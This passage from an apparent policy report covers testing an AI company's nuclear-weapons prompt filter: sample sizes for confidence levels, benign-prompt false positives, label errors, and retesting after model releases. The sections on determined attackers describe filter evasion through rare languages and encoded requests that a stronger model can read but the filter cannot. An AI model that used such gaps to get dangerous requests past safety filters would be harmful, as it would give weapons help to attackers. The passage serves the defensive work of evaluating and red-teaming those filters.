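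| Detection rate to show, at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 6,290 |

Before testing starts, the experts have to choose the number of prompts and how many misses to allow. Otherwise they could keep adding prompts after a miss until the filter passed.

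The test that allows no misses is strict. A filter with a true detection rate of 99.5% would pass the 299-prompt version only about 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.9% would fail about a quarter of the time. A filter with the 94.8% rate from the 2025 test would miss about 16 prompts and have almost no chance of passing. Failing the test is therefore a poor reason to call a filter bad, and the laboratory should publish how many prompts the filter missed as well as whether it passed.

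The test also needs more benign prompts. If the filter flagged none of 299 benign prompts, a verifier could say with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 1%. With about 81 prompts, the verifier could only say that the rate is below 3.6%. The experts should include some benign prompts that are hard to tell from concerning ones, such as a student's questions about how neutrons behave in a reactor.

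An expert who took ten minutes over each concerning prompt would need about 50 hours for 299 prompts and about 500 hours for 2,995. A weapons laboratory could spare 500 hours, but the labels would probably not be accurate enough. If the experts wrongly labelled one harmless prompt in 500 as concerning, a perfect filter would appear to miss about six prompts out of 2,995. A claim of 99.9% needs more accurate labels than that, on a subject where experts sometimes disagree. It seems more sensible to aim for 99% and use the remaining hours to try to break the filter.

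### Why a random sample says little about a determined attacker

An attacker doesn't pick prompts at random, so he may find a gap that the experts' prompts rarely touch.

Suppose the filter misses every prompt in a certain rare language, and one in a thousand of the experts' prompts would be in that language. A random set of 299 prompts would include none in that language about 74% of the time, so a filter with no other flaw would usually pass. Even a set of 2,995 prompts would miss the gap about 5% of the time, and if it included just one prompt in that language, the measured detection rate would still be 99.97%. An attacker who knew about the gap would write every prompt in that language, and the filter would detect none of them.

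Testing a larger random sample of questions cannot rule out a successful attack, because there are practically unlimited ways to phrase a question and an attacker needs only one that works. The random test is still worth doing because it shows whether the filter handles ordinary attempts, and some people who ask for help with a weapon are not skilled at hiding it.

A second cleared team would have to look for the gaps deliberately, with access to the filter's scores, as government testers did with Anthropic's other filters. The team could publish how many attacks worked and how many hours each took. Those figures would be a better measure of how well the filter resists a determined adversary than any percentage from the random test.

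### Testing again after each change

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. For instance, an engineer who reduces false flags on news stories may also let through dangerous questions that resemble those stories.

A new model can invalidate a filter's test result even if the filter hasn't changed. People sometimes disguise a request in a code or an obscure language. If the old model can't understand the disguised request, the filter's failure to catch it does no harm. A more capable model may understand the request and answer it, while the same small filter still can't decode it. The experts would also have to add test prompts for anything dangerous that only the new model can help with.

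Anthropic released or upgraded its leading models at least three times between September and November 2026. Writing 299 new concerning prompts for each of three releases would take about 150 hours in total, which is manageable. The secure version of the test would take less time, because prompts the company has never seen can be reused, at least until the totals or the new risk indicators have revealed too much. The attack by a second team takes far more work, so the NNSA might reserve it for new models and major changes to the filter, and use the 299 prompts for smaller updates.
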